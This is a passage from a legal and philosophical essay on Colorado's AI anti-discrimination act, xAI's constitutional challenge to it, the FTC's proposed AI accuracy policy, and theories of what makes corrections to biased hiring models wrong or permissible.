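Some ways of widening a pool raise discrimination problems. A recruiting tool that sent job invitations only to people it identified as Black would classify people by race and deny everyone else an opportunity. The reference to a "participant pool" could cause more trouble. Choosing participants by race for a training program with 20 places might count as expanding the pool, but it would also decide who got a place. Under its July 2025 guidance, the Justice Department would also object to some recruiting by geographic area.

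The exemption applied only to Colorado's AI act, so it would not have made any of these practices lawful. A rejected applicant could still have sued under Title VII, section 1981 or Colorado's general anti-discrimination statute. The second claim therefore depends on whether a state violates the Constitution by exempting some private discrimination from one of its laws.

*Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967) is probably the department's most useful precedent. California's voters had amended the state constitution to protect property owners' right to refuse to sell or rent to anyone they chose. The amendment did not mention race, but the US Supreme Court struck it down, 5 to 4, because it would encourage private discrimination and involve the state in it. The department could argue that Colorado's exemption similarly encouraged discrimination in favour of minorities. But California's amendment took away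 the legislature's power to prohibit housing discrimination, whereas Colorado left its other prohibitions in place.

The wording of the act gives the department a better argument. If algorithmic discrimination included only unlawful treatment, a company that widened its pool lawfully would not have needed an exemption, so the exemption must have excused something unlawful or had no purpose. But the same provision exempted testing a system for bias, which is also generally lawful. Legislators probably wanted to reassure companies that they could test their systems and recruit widely. If a court had disagreed, it could probably have struck out the words about diversity and left the rest of the act standing.

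### Is a corrected model the developer's speech?

xAI's free-speech claim goes beyond hiring. The company argued that Colorado would force it to change Grok's training, system instructions and outputs to conform to the state's views. Its complaint, as HR Dive quotes it, accuses Colorado of trying to "embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems. xAI also argues that developing a model is itself a form of expression, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026).

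The duty of care applied only to systems that make or substantially influence decisions such as who gets a job or a loan, so it did not cover most of Grok's conversations, such as answers to questions about racial justice. If an employer used Grok to rank applicants, the act would apply because the ranking would influence who was hired. The Supreme Court explained in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on discrimination in hiring may require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without becoming a regulation of speech. A ranking that keeps people out of a job because of their race is hard to distinguish from that sign.

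xAI has a stronger argument about training, because retraining a general-purpose model to treat applicants fairly can also change how it writes essays and answers political questions. The strength of this argument depends on whether a narrower correction would work. xAI could apply one only for customers that use Grok in hiring, or it could prohibit that use in its contracts, since a developer's duty covered only the "intended and contracted uses" of its system. Either choice would leave Grok's other answers alone.

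In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive, but it left open whether the same is true when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour. The Court has not decided whether a language model's output is its developer's speech.

The Colorado act's disclosure rules may have been easier to challenge than its duty of care. Developers had to publish a summary of how they managed the risk of discrimination. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined hate speech and similar content. Colorado could reply that describing the known faults of hiring software is more like putting a warning on a product than taking a position on hate speech.

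### Suspension and replacement

On April 27, 2026, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the parties' agreement to pause the case. xAI plans to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the suit continues. Companies face no penalties or investigations for violations of the act that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also covers any replacement act that the legislature passed in the same session.

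On May 14, Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which contains no duty of reasonable care, no definition of algorithmic discrimination and no exemption for diversity. It also drops the required risk-management programs and impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) notes. The Justice Department's two claims therefore concern provisions that the new act removes.

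From January 1, 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. They must give anyone who is rejected a plain description of the system's role within 30 days. That person can also ask how to correct inaccurate data and can request a human review, which the company must provide if commercially reasonable.

The new act does not require companies to correct bias, but existing discrimination law may. The act confirms that both developers and their customers can be liable under state discrimination law, and it divides fault between them by their share of responsibility. A developer is liable only if the customer used the system in a way the developer intended or agreed to. A contract can't make one company pay for discrimination that the other committed.

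The new act also affects companies that correct bias voluntarily. A developer must notify customers of updates that are likely to materially change a system's results, which would include debiasing fine-tuning that changed who got interviews. Companies must keep compliance records for three years, and these may include "documentation of material mitigation changes". In a discrimination suit, such records could help either side, depending on whether they show that the employer was correcting a faulty input or aiming for a ratio.

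The new act does not appear to postpone the old one, so the 2024 duties may have applied since June 30, 2026. This makes little practical difference, because only the Attorney General can enforce them and the court's order prevents him from doing so.

Weiser must adopt rules under the new act by January 1, 2027. His office published a draft on August 11 and scheduled a public hearing for October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026). xAI has 28 days after he adopts the final rules to request its injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. If Weiser meets his deadline, xAI will have to act by the end of January. It had not filed the request by mid-November.

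The suit is still open, but a court is unlikely to rule on a duty and an exemption that no longer exist. The Justice Department could argue that the new act, by preserving liability under other state laws, still pressures companies to balance groups. But the department would then in effect be challenging those older laws rather than the new act.

### The argument about truthful outputs

The federal government is also trying to limit state AI laws through executive action. In Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, President Trump criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name and established a task force to litigate against state AI laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) connects the task force to the Justice Department's role in the xAI case.

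The order also required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026).

The FTC responded in July 2026 with its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which is still a proposal. The FTC reasons that customers expect AI systems to aim for accuracy, so a company that steers its system towards another goal without telling them may deceive them. Under the proposal, obeying a state law would be no defence. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the proposal suggests that Colorado's law could make a company suppress a correct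 result to avoid unequal outcomes between groups.

Some bias corrections suppress correct results, but others make a model's results more accurate. If an employer replaces an input that underrates an able applicant from group B, its model becomes more accurate. If her low score is accurate and the employer raises it to offset past discrimination, the correction suppresses a correct result. The FTC's concern is mistaken in the first case and reasonable in the second. In *Ewert*, the duty to test for bias was a duty of accuracy.

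Whether an output is truthful can also depend on what the model is meant to predict. When Obermeyer and colleagues switched a health-care model's target from cost to illness, they changed the question rather than replacing a true answer with a false one.

The test also fits poorly with discrimination law. Using separate cut-offs for racial groups does not make the model's outputs any less truthful, but it is the correction Title VII most clearly forbids.

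The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* (2026) accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to reduce bias as ideological and inaccurate. In the passage on Colorado reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), however, the FTC warns only that steering a system against customers' reasonable expectations "may deceive" them. It adds that a company may be able to avoid the problem by describing its model's aims truthfully.

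This concession weakens the argument that federal law overrides Colorado's. The 2024 act required developers to tell customers what they had done to reduce discrimination, so a developer could have corrected its model, disclosed the correction and obeyed both Colorado and federal law. The FTC's proposal also names Colorado's revised act, which does not itself require anyone to change an output. Companies may still correct their models to avoid liability under older discrimination laws, but they have the same reason to do so under Title VII, a federal statute. If correcting a model for that reason were deceptive, a company could deceive its customers by complying with Title VII.

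In a policy statement, an agency explains how it intends to enforce the law, but courts decide whether federal law overrides state law. EPIC (2026) argues that the FTC has no authority to displace state laws this way and that obeying them does not deceive anyone. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that state AI laws raise free-speech problems, but it urges caution about the FTC's power to decide what makes a model accurate. These positions are consistent, because a federal standard of accuracy could also pressure developers to change what their models produce.

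### Colorado's exemption and section 15(2)

Like section 15(2) of the Canadian Charter, Colorado's exemption treats measures meant to overcome disadvantage as different from the discrimination that the surrounding law prohibits. Section 15(2) is part of Canada's constitution, so a government can use it to defend a law. The US Constitution has no such provision, and the Justice Department treated Colorado's exemption as proof that the state was violating equal protection.

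Section 15(2) protects governments, whereas Colorado's exemption protected developers and the organisations that used their systems. In that respect, Colorado's exemption was closer to section 16 of the Canadian Human Rights Act. Section 15(2) can also protect a program that reserves an opportunity for one group, as it did in *Kapp*, but Colorado's exemption covered only efforts to expand a pool.

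Colorado's wording was broader than section 15(2) in one respect, because it let a company seek to "increase diversity" without showing that anyone was disadvantaged, for instance by using AI to find more male applicants for nursing jobs. A Canadian government relying on section 15(2) would have to identify a disadvantaged group. Colorado's other permitted purpose, redressing historical discrimination, would fit the Canadian test more easily.

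Suppose Ontario passed Colorado's 2024 act, including the exemption. Someone from group A who missed an opportunity because a company had recruited from group B might argue that the exemption violated section 15(1). Ontario could reply that the exemption was meant to help disadvantaged groups and that wider recruitment was a rational way to do so. Ontario would probably win if group B was disadvantaged in the relevant field. The duty to prevent discrimination would be even easier to defend, because Ontario's Human Rights Code already prohibits adverse-effect discrimination by private employers.

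Ontario would face a greater constitutional risk if it protected too few people. In *Vriend v. Alberta* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Alberta had violated section 15 by leaving sexual orientation out of its human rights statute, and the Court added the missing protection. In *Alliance*, it struck down changes that weakened Quebec's pay-equity law. These cases would not necessarily prevent Ontario from repealing an AI act, as Colorado did. If the Human Rights Code still prohibited the same discrimination, Ontario could argue that the repeal removed procedures without taking away anyone's protection.

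## What makes differential treatment wrong, and does correction share that wrong?

Canada's constitution protects efforts to help disadvantaged groups and the US Constitution does not, but neither settles whether such efforts wrong anyone. That depends on what makes discrimination wrong, which judges and philosophers disagree about.

Two corrections by the employer with 200 applicants illustrate the disagreement. The employer first removes the input that mismeasures group B, which changes the interviews from 50 for A and 30 for B to 45 and 35. Suppose the remaining gap exists because B's applicants really do have less of the experience the job requires, since earlier employers refused to hire people from B. To offset this, the employer lowers B's cut-off and raises A's until each group gets 40 interviews. Group A loses five interviews with each correction.

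### The case for treating people as individuals

Racially segregated schools sorted children by race and also perpetuated racism by suggesting that Black people were inferior, as Driver (2024) points out. Anticlassificationists object to the sorting, while antisubordinationists object to the message and its effects. In *The American Civil Rights Tradition*, Balkin and Siegel (2003) ask which of these principles that tradition embodies. Both principles condemn segregated schools, but the choice between them matters when someone sorts people by race to help them.

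US Supreme Court justices have mostly defended anticlassification by arguing that the government must treat people as individuals and not merely as members of a "racial, religious, sexual or national class". The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, finds several different objections to classification in this argument.

Some justices object to inferring what people are like from their race. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), a prosecutor removed Black jurors from a white defendant's trial. The majority held that race cannot be a proxy for a juror's bias or competence. Justice Scalia dissented and saw no insult in the removals, because he thought all groups tend to have their own sympathies.

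Others object to the labels themselves. To integrate their schools, Seattle and Louisville considered race when assigning pupils. Parents had to describe a child as "white" or "nonwhite" in Seattle, and as "black" or "other" in Louisville. Justice Kennedy thought this reduced children to an assigned racial identity, even though the districts mostly did not guess what any child was like. Justice Thomas has written that whenever the government makes race relevant to benefits or burdens, "it demeans us all".

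Scalia also argued that a focus on the individual rules out "a creditor or a debtor race". On this view, a remedy for past wrongs should not take an opportunity from someone who did not commit them.

These objections barely apply to removing the faulty input. The employer compares the groups to find the fault, but then applies one formula to everyone. The objections all apply to the lower cut-off, because the employer sorts applicants by group, assumes that everyone in B suffered from the earlier exclusion, and takes interviews away from people in A who excluded nobody.

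Eidelson replies that Scalia's argument takes its most important point for granted, which is that an applicant has a right not to lose out because of her race. If she has that right, a better balance between groups may not justify violating it, but Scalia does not explain why she has it.

### Respect for people's choices

In Eidelson's own account, people are individuals in a morally important sense because they are autonomous: they make their own choices and partly shape their own lives. To respect someone as an individual, a decision-maker must consider relevant evidence of those choices when it is reasonably available. An employer fails to do this if it rejects a former prisoner because of his record despite obvious evidence that he has reformed. Considering a person's race is a failure of the same kind only if it keeps the decision-maker from taking account of what she has done.

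By this standard, removing the faulty input is more respectful to B's applicants, because the input understated what they had achieved. Eidelson also thinks that respect for individuals favours race-based efforts to cancel out racial bias where it has distorted the evidence that colleges use in admissions. He should therefore not object in principle to a model that keeps the faulty input but gives it less weight for B.

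The lower cut-off isn't inherently disrespectful either, as long as the employer still considers each person's record. It might be disrespectful by convention, as failing to make eye contact can be. If most people regard separate cut-offs as an insult, an employer that uses them may convey one. Eidelson thinks a court that enforces such a convention should do so "with regret rather than indignation", since there is no deeper wrong.

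This is a good reply to the claim that taking account of race always denies someone's individuality, but it also permits a lot that most people would condemn. A lender could mark down B's applicants because B's members default more often on average, and still read every file carefully. That lender would not necessarily fail to respect anyone's individuality. In his book *Discrimination and Disrespect*, Eidelson argues more broadly that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for the personhood of the people it disfavours. He does not claim that individuality should be the main concern of equality law, so the case for treating the lender and the employer differently can rest on other grounds.

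### The wrong of keeping a group down

In *The Accumulation of Disadvantages* (2018), the legal scholar Owen Fiss locates the wrong in the lasting subordination of a racial group, to which neutral rules can also contribute. He calls discrimination, the sorting of people by race, "an instrument for achieving the wrong, not the wrong itself".

Fiss's first example is a 1969 Supreme Court decision about Gaston County, which required voters to pass a literacy test. Black residents had received an inferior education as children, some of them in other counties or states. The Court condemned the test even though the voting officials had not run the schools. Fiss infers a principle of cumulative responsibility, under which no institution may aggravate, perpetuate or even carry over a disadvantage that another institution imposed on Black people. He imagines the head of a company asking "Why me?"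 and answers that the company is responsible for how it chooses its employees, and that every member of the community, "even one born yesterday", has a duty to help end the racial hierarchy.

An employer that accepted this principle would have to remove the faulty input. The lower cut-off also serves Fiss's aim, because B's lack of experience is a disadvantage carried over from other employers. But he describes more limited duties, those of disparate-impact law, which never requires a company to hire people who cannot do the job adequately. Fiss therefore offers a strong reason to allow the lower cut-off if B's extra interviewees are capable, but a weaker reason to require it.

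Aleinikoff credits Fiss with explaining why policies that help subordinated groups deserve a different standard from policies that harm them. *Kapp* reflects a similar idea. The drawback is that the theory gives less weight to individuals. In a *Boston Review* essay on immigrants' rights, Fiss describes antidiscrimination as a guarantee of fairness to individuals who compete for scarce opportunities such as jobs. His own principle concerns the social structure a rule creates, so he considers the innocence of the people it excludes irrelevant. That argument is convincing for the immigrants he was writing about, whom the law shut out of schools, work and welfare, because nobody deserves to become an outcast. It is less convincing as an answer to A's applicants, who may have a fair complaint even though losing an interview will not make them outcasts.

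### Demeaning people, limiting their freedom and harming them

A state refuses to license drivers under 16, and a company avoids hiring women between 20 and 40. Both treat people differently because of their age, but most people would condemn only the company. In *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that a distinction is wrong when it demeans any of the people it affects. Whether it demeans them depends on what it expresses in its social setting, whatever the decision-maker intended. She thinks prejudice, stereotyping and departures from merit do not fully explain why people condemn some distinctions and accept others.

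Removing the faulty input demeans nobody. The lower cut-off probably does not demean A's members if their group has long been advantaged, since few people would take it to mean that they matter less. It is more likely to demean B's members by implying that they cannot meet the ordinary standard. The employer could reduce this risk by explaining that other companies had kept them from gaining experience. Hellman's view is harder to apply to the uncorrected model. If an input lowers each B applicant's score by a few points and nobody knows, it is unclear what using the model expresses about them.

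Sophia Moreau, who also wrote about *Kapp*, argues in *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality* that discrimination can fail to treat people as equals by unfairly subordinating them, by infringing their deliberative freedom or by denying them a basic good. Any one of these is enough to make discrimination wrong. Deliberative freedom is the freedom to make choices about one's life without having to treat one's race, sex or a similar trait as a burden. A basic good is something people need in order to be equal members of society and to see themselves that way. Rebecca Cook's *The Importance of a Pluralist Account of Discrimination* (2020) gives the example of timely maternity care.

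The faulty input could wrong B's applicants in several of these ways. It adds to their group's exclusion. If it picks up clues such as languages or hobbies, they have to decide whether to leave parts of their lives off their résumés. Work may be a basic good, though a single interview hardly is, and an applicant could lose access to work if every employer in an industry bought the same model. Moreau regards both direct and indirect discrimination as forms of negligence, so an employer that never tested its model presumably could not excuse itself by saying it meant no harm.

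Her account also gives more weight to complaints from A than Fiss's does. A man who has to plan his career around a lasting preference for women loses some deliberative freedom, even if nobody subordinates him. But in *Three ways of failing to treat others as equals*, Hellman suspects that lost freedom and denied goods both reduce to unfair subordination. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, argues that deliberative freedom is not a distinct ground for objecting to discrimination. If they are right, the man's complaint is much weaker.

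In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen explains why discrimination is wrong by the harm it does. Ferracioli, in a review of the book, calls this account "desert-prioritarian", which roughly means that a harm counts for more when it falls on someone who is badly off, after adjusting for what that person deserves. The employer would therefore have to look at which individuals gain and lose. The lower cut-off could be justified if B's extra interviewees had poor prospects through no fault of their own and the people they replaced would easily find other interviews. It would be hard to justify if the people from A were poor and those from B were comfortable. Removing the faulty input also helps the employer make better choices.

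But harm does not explain every complaint. Suppose the faulty input lowers a strong applicant's score, but she gets her interview anyway. The employer has misjudged her, though she has lost nothing. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (2024) notes that scholars often discuss the social effects of AI in terms of harm. They could easily overlook a case like hers.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, now considers the prospects of any single-factor theory "bleak". He argues that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations can each explain some clear cases of direct discrimination, but that they explain indirect discrimination, implicit bias and algorithms less well. This is a good reason not to judge a correction by one theory alone.

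None of these theories gives a strong reason to forbid removing the faulty input, but they differ on whether the employer wrongs B by keeping it. Fiss and Moreau would probably say the employer does, whereas an anticlassificationist would see a neutral rule and find no wrong unless the employer kept the input to exclude people from B. Eidelson starts from individuals and finds nothing inherently wrong with the lower cut-off, so the disagreement about it is not simply between people who value individuals and people who value groups. Only those who think sorting by group is wrong in itself would condemn the lower cut-off regardless of its effects and meaning.

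### The people who lose interviews

An applicant from A who loses her interview because of the separate cut-offs can say that she would do the job better than the person who replaced her, and that she never kept anyone from B out of work. Many of the people who benefited from the earlier exclusion already have jobs, and the applicants from A who lose interviews are the ones who only just qualified.

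The preference burdens fewer people than it may seem to. With separate cut-offs, 60 of A's 100 applicants get no interview, but 55 of them would not have got one from the repaired model either. All 60 might blame the preference, but those 55 would be mistaken. Liu (2002) makes a similar argument about selective university admissions in *The Causation Fallacy*. The argument does not answer the complaint of the other five, who would have got an interview from the repaired model.

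A better reply is that leaving the model alone also harms innocent people. B's applicants lost five interviews because the faulty input misjudged members of their group. The uncorrected model therefore distributed burdens by group, even if it contained no group label. This reply fully answers A's applicants when the employer removes the input, because they lose only the benefit of an error.

That answer is only partial when the employer lowers B's cut-off. Blameless people lose either way, since B's applicants lack experience because other employers wrongly denied it to them. But the model's assessments of them are no longer wrong, and the employer is choosing to pass over stronger candidates. Fiss would reply that the employer is responsible for carrying the earlier injustice forward. That is a reason for the employer to bear a burden, but it does not explain why five applicants should bear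 it instead. The employer could avoid passing over those five by interviewing 85 people, 45 from A and 40 from B, but the same conflict would arise when it decided whom to hire.

### Crude groups, uneven benefits and stigma

Group categories can combine people with very different histories. Aleinikoff reports that critics have asked whether Fiss's theory covers the elderly, disabled people, gay people or the poor. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, in *Status Inequality and Social Groups* (2011), calls Fiss's concept of social groups "too naturalistic and reifying", meaning it treats them as more natural and fixed than they are. *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction*, a reply to Fiss, adds that equality involves more than the experience of Black and white Americans.

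This matters little when the employer removes a faulty input, because it uses the categories only to find the fault. With separate cut-offs, a person's category decides which standard applies. An applicant from B who has just arrived from abroad gets the lower cut-off even if no local employer ever turned her away. Defenders of separate cut-offs can reply that the employers who refused to hire people from B relied on the same crude category, so the category may be the best available guide to whom they harmed. This reply is fair if nearly every employer excluded people from B, but poor if only a few did.

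The lower cut-off may also miss the people who most need help. It adds the applicants ranked 36th to 40th in B but does nothing for the 60 below them, who may include those the earlier exclusion hurt most. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's harm-based account, this objection has considerable weight. Fiss could answer that a group's standing improves when more of its members hold good jobs, even if those members were already relatively well off. The objection does not apply to removing the faulty input, because a wealthy applicant has as good a claim to an accurate score as a poor one.

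The lower cut-off also risks stigmatising members of B. Colleagues who learn about it may suspect that everyone from B needed it. Thirty-five of B's 40 interviewees would have qualified under the repaired model, but colleagues cannot tell which ones, so those 35 could face suspicion because of a policy that helped the other five. But low selection rates can stigmatise people too, since anyone who sees few members of B in a job may conclude that they are bad at it. Eidelson adds that judges help create the insult when they compare affirmative action to white supremacy. An employer should want evidence of how much damage stigma does before relying on separate cut-offs.

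### Can a prediction treat anyone as an individual?

Every predictive model scores people by their resemblance to others, even before any correction. People who object to corrections often assume instead that the original model assessed applicants as individuals and that the correction turned them into group members. Suppose 200 past employees had a gap of more than a year in their work history, and 120 of them did the job well. If a model's only information about a new applicant is that she has such a gap, it gives her a 60% chance of doing well because 60% of those 200 people did.

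More information puts her in a smaller group. If she took time off to look after children, as 50 of the 200 did, and 40 of those 50 did well, her chance rises to 80%, but that figure is still based on other people. If the model used so many details that nobody in its records matched her, it would have to rely on people who resembled her less closely.

Eidelson distinguishes two senses of treating people as individuals. In the thin sense, it means deciding case by case, using narrower categories. This is a matter of degree and applies to animals too. A town that tests every dog for safety treats dogs more individually than a town that bans certain breeds, but it still singles them out for being dogs. In this sense, a model that uses applicants' race can treat them more individually than one that does not, because it uses one more detail about each person.

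The other sense concerns respect. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that respecting people as individuals does not require giving up generalisations. By his standard, an employer can use a predictive model respectfully if the model takes proper account of what applicants have done and the employer remembers that they may choose to act differently than it predicts. Group data can help meet the first condition by revealing that the model wrongly assesses the records of people from B.

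The original model therefore also treated people as group members. It grouped them by traits such as having a career gap, and its faulty input misjudged members of B in particular. Unlike the original and repaired models, the corrected model has separate cut-offs for A and B, so group membership decides which standard applies.

An anticlassificationist could accept all this and object to generalising by race rather than to generalising itself. She would then have to explain how race differs from a career gap. The most obvious difference is that people have long used race to demean and subordinate others, but that is a better reason to condemn uses of race that continue this than uses meant to undo it.

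She could also argue that racial sorting is too dangerous to entrust to anyone, however good their aims. This is a serious argument, and the majority in *SFFA* relied on a similar distrust of official judgment. But Eidelson distinguishes this precautionary argument from the claim that racial sorting wrongs each person it affects. If the case against the lower cut-off is only precautionary, an applicant from A who loses her interview can ask a court to enforce a rule that protects society, but she needs a further argument to show that the employer wronged her.
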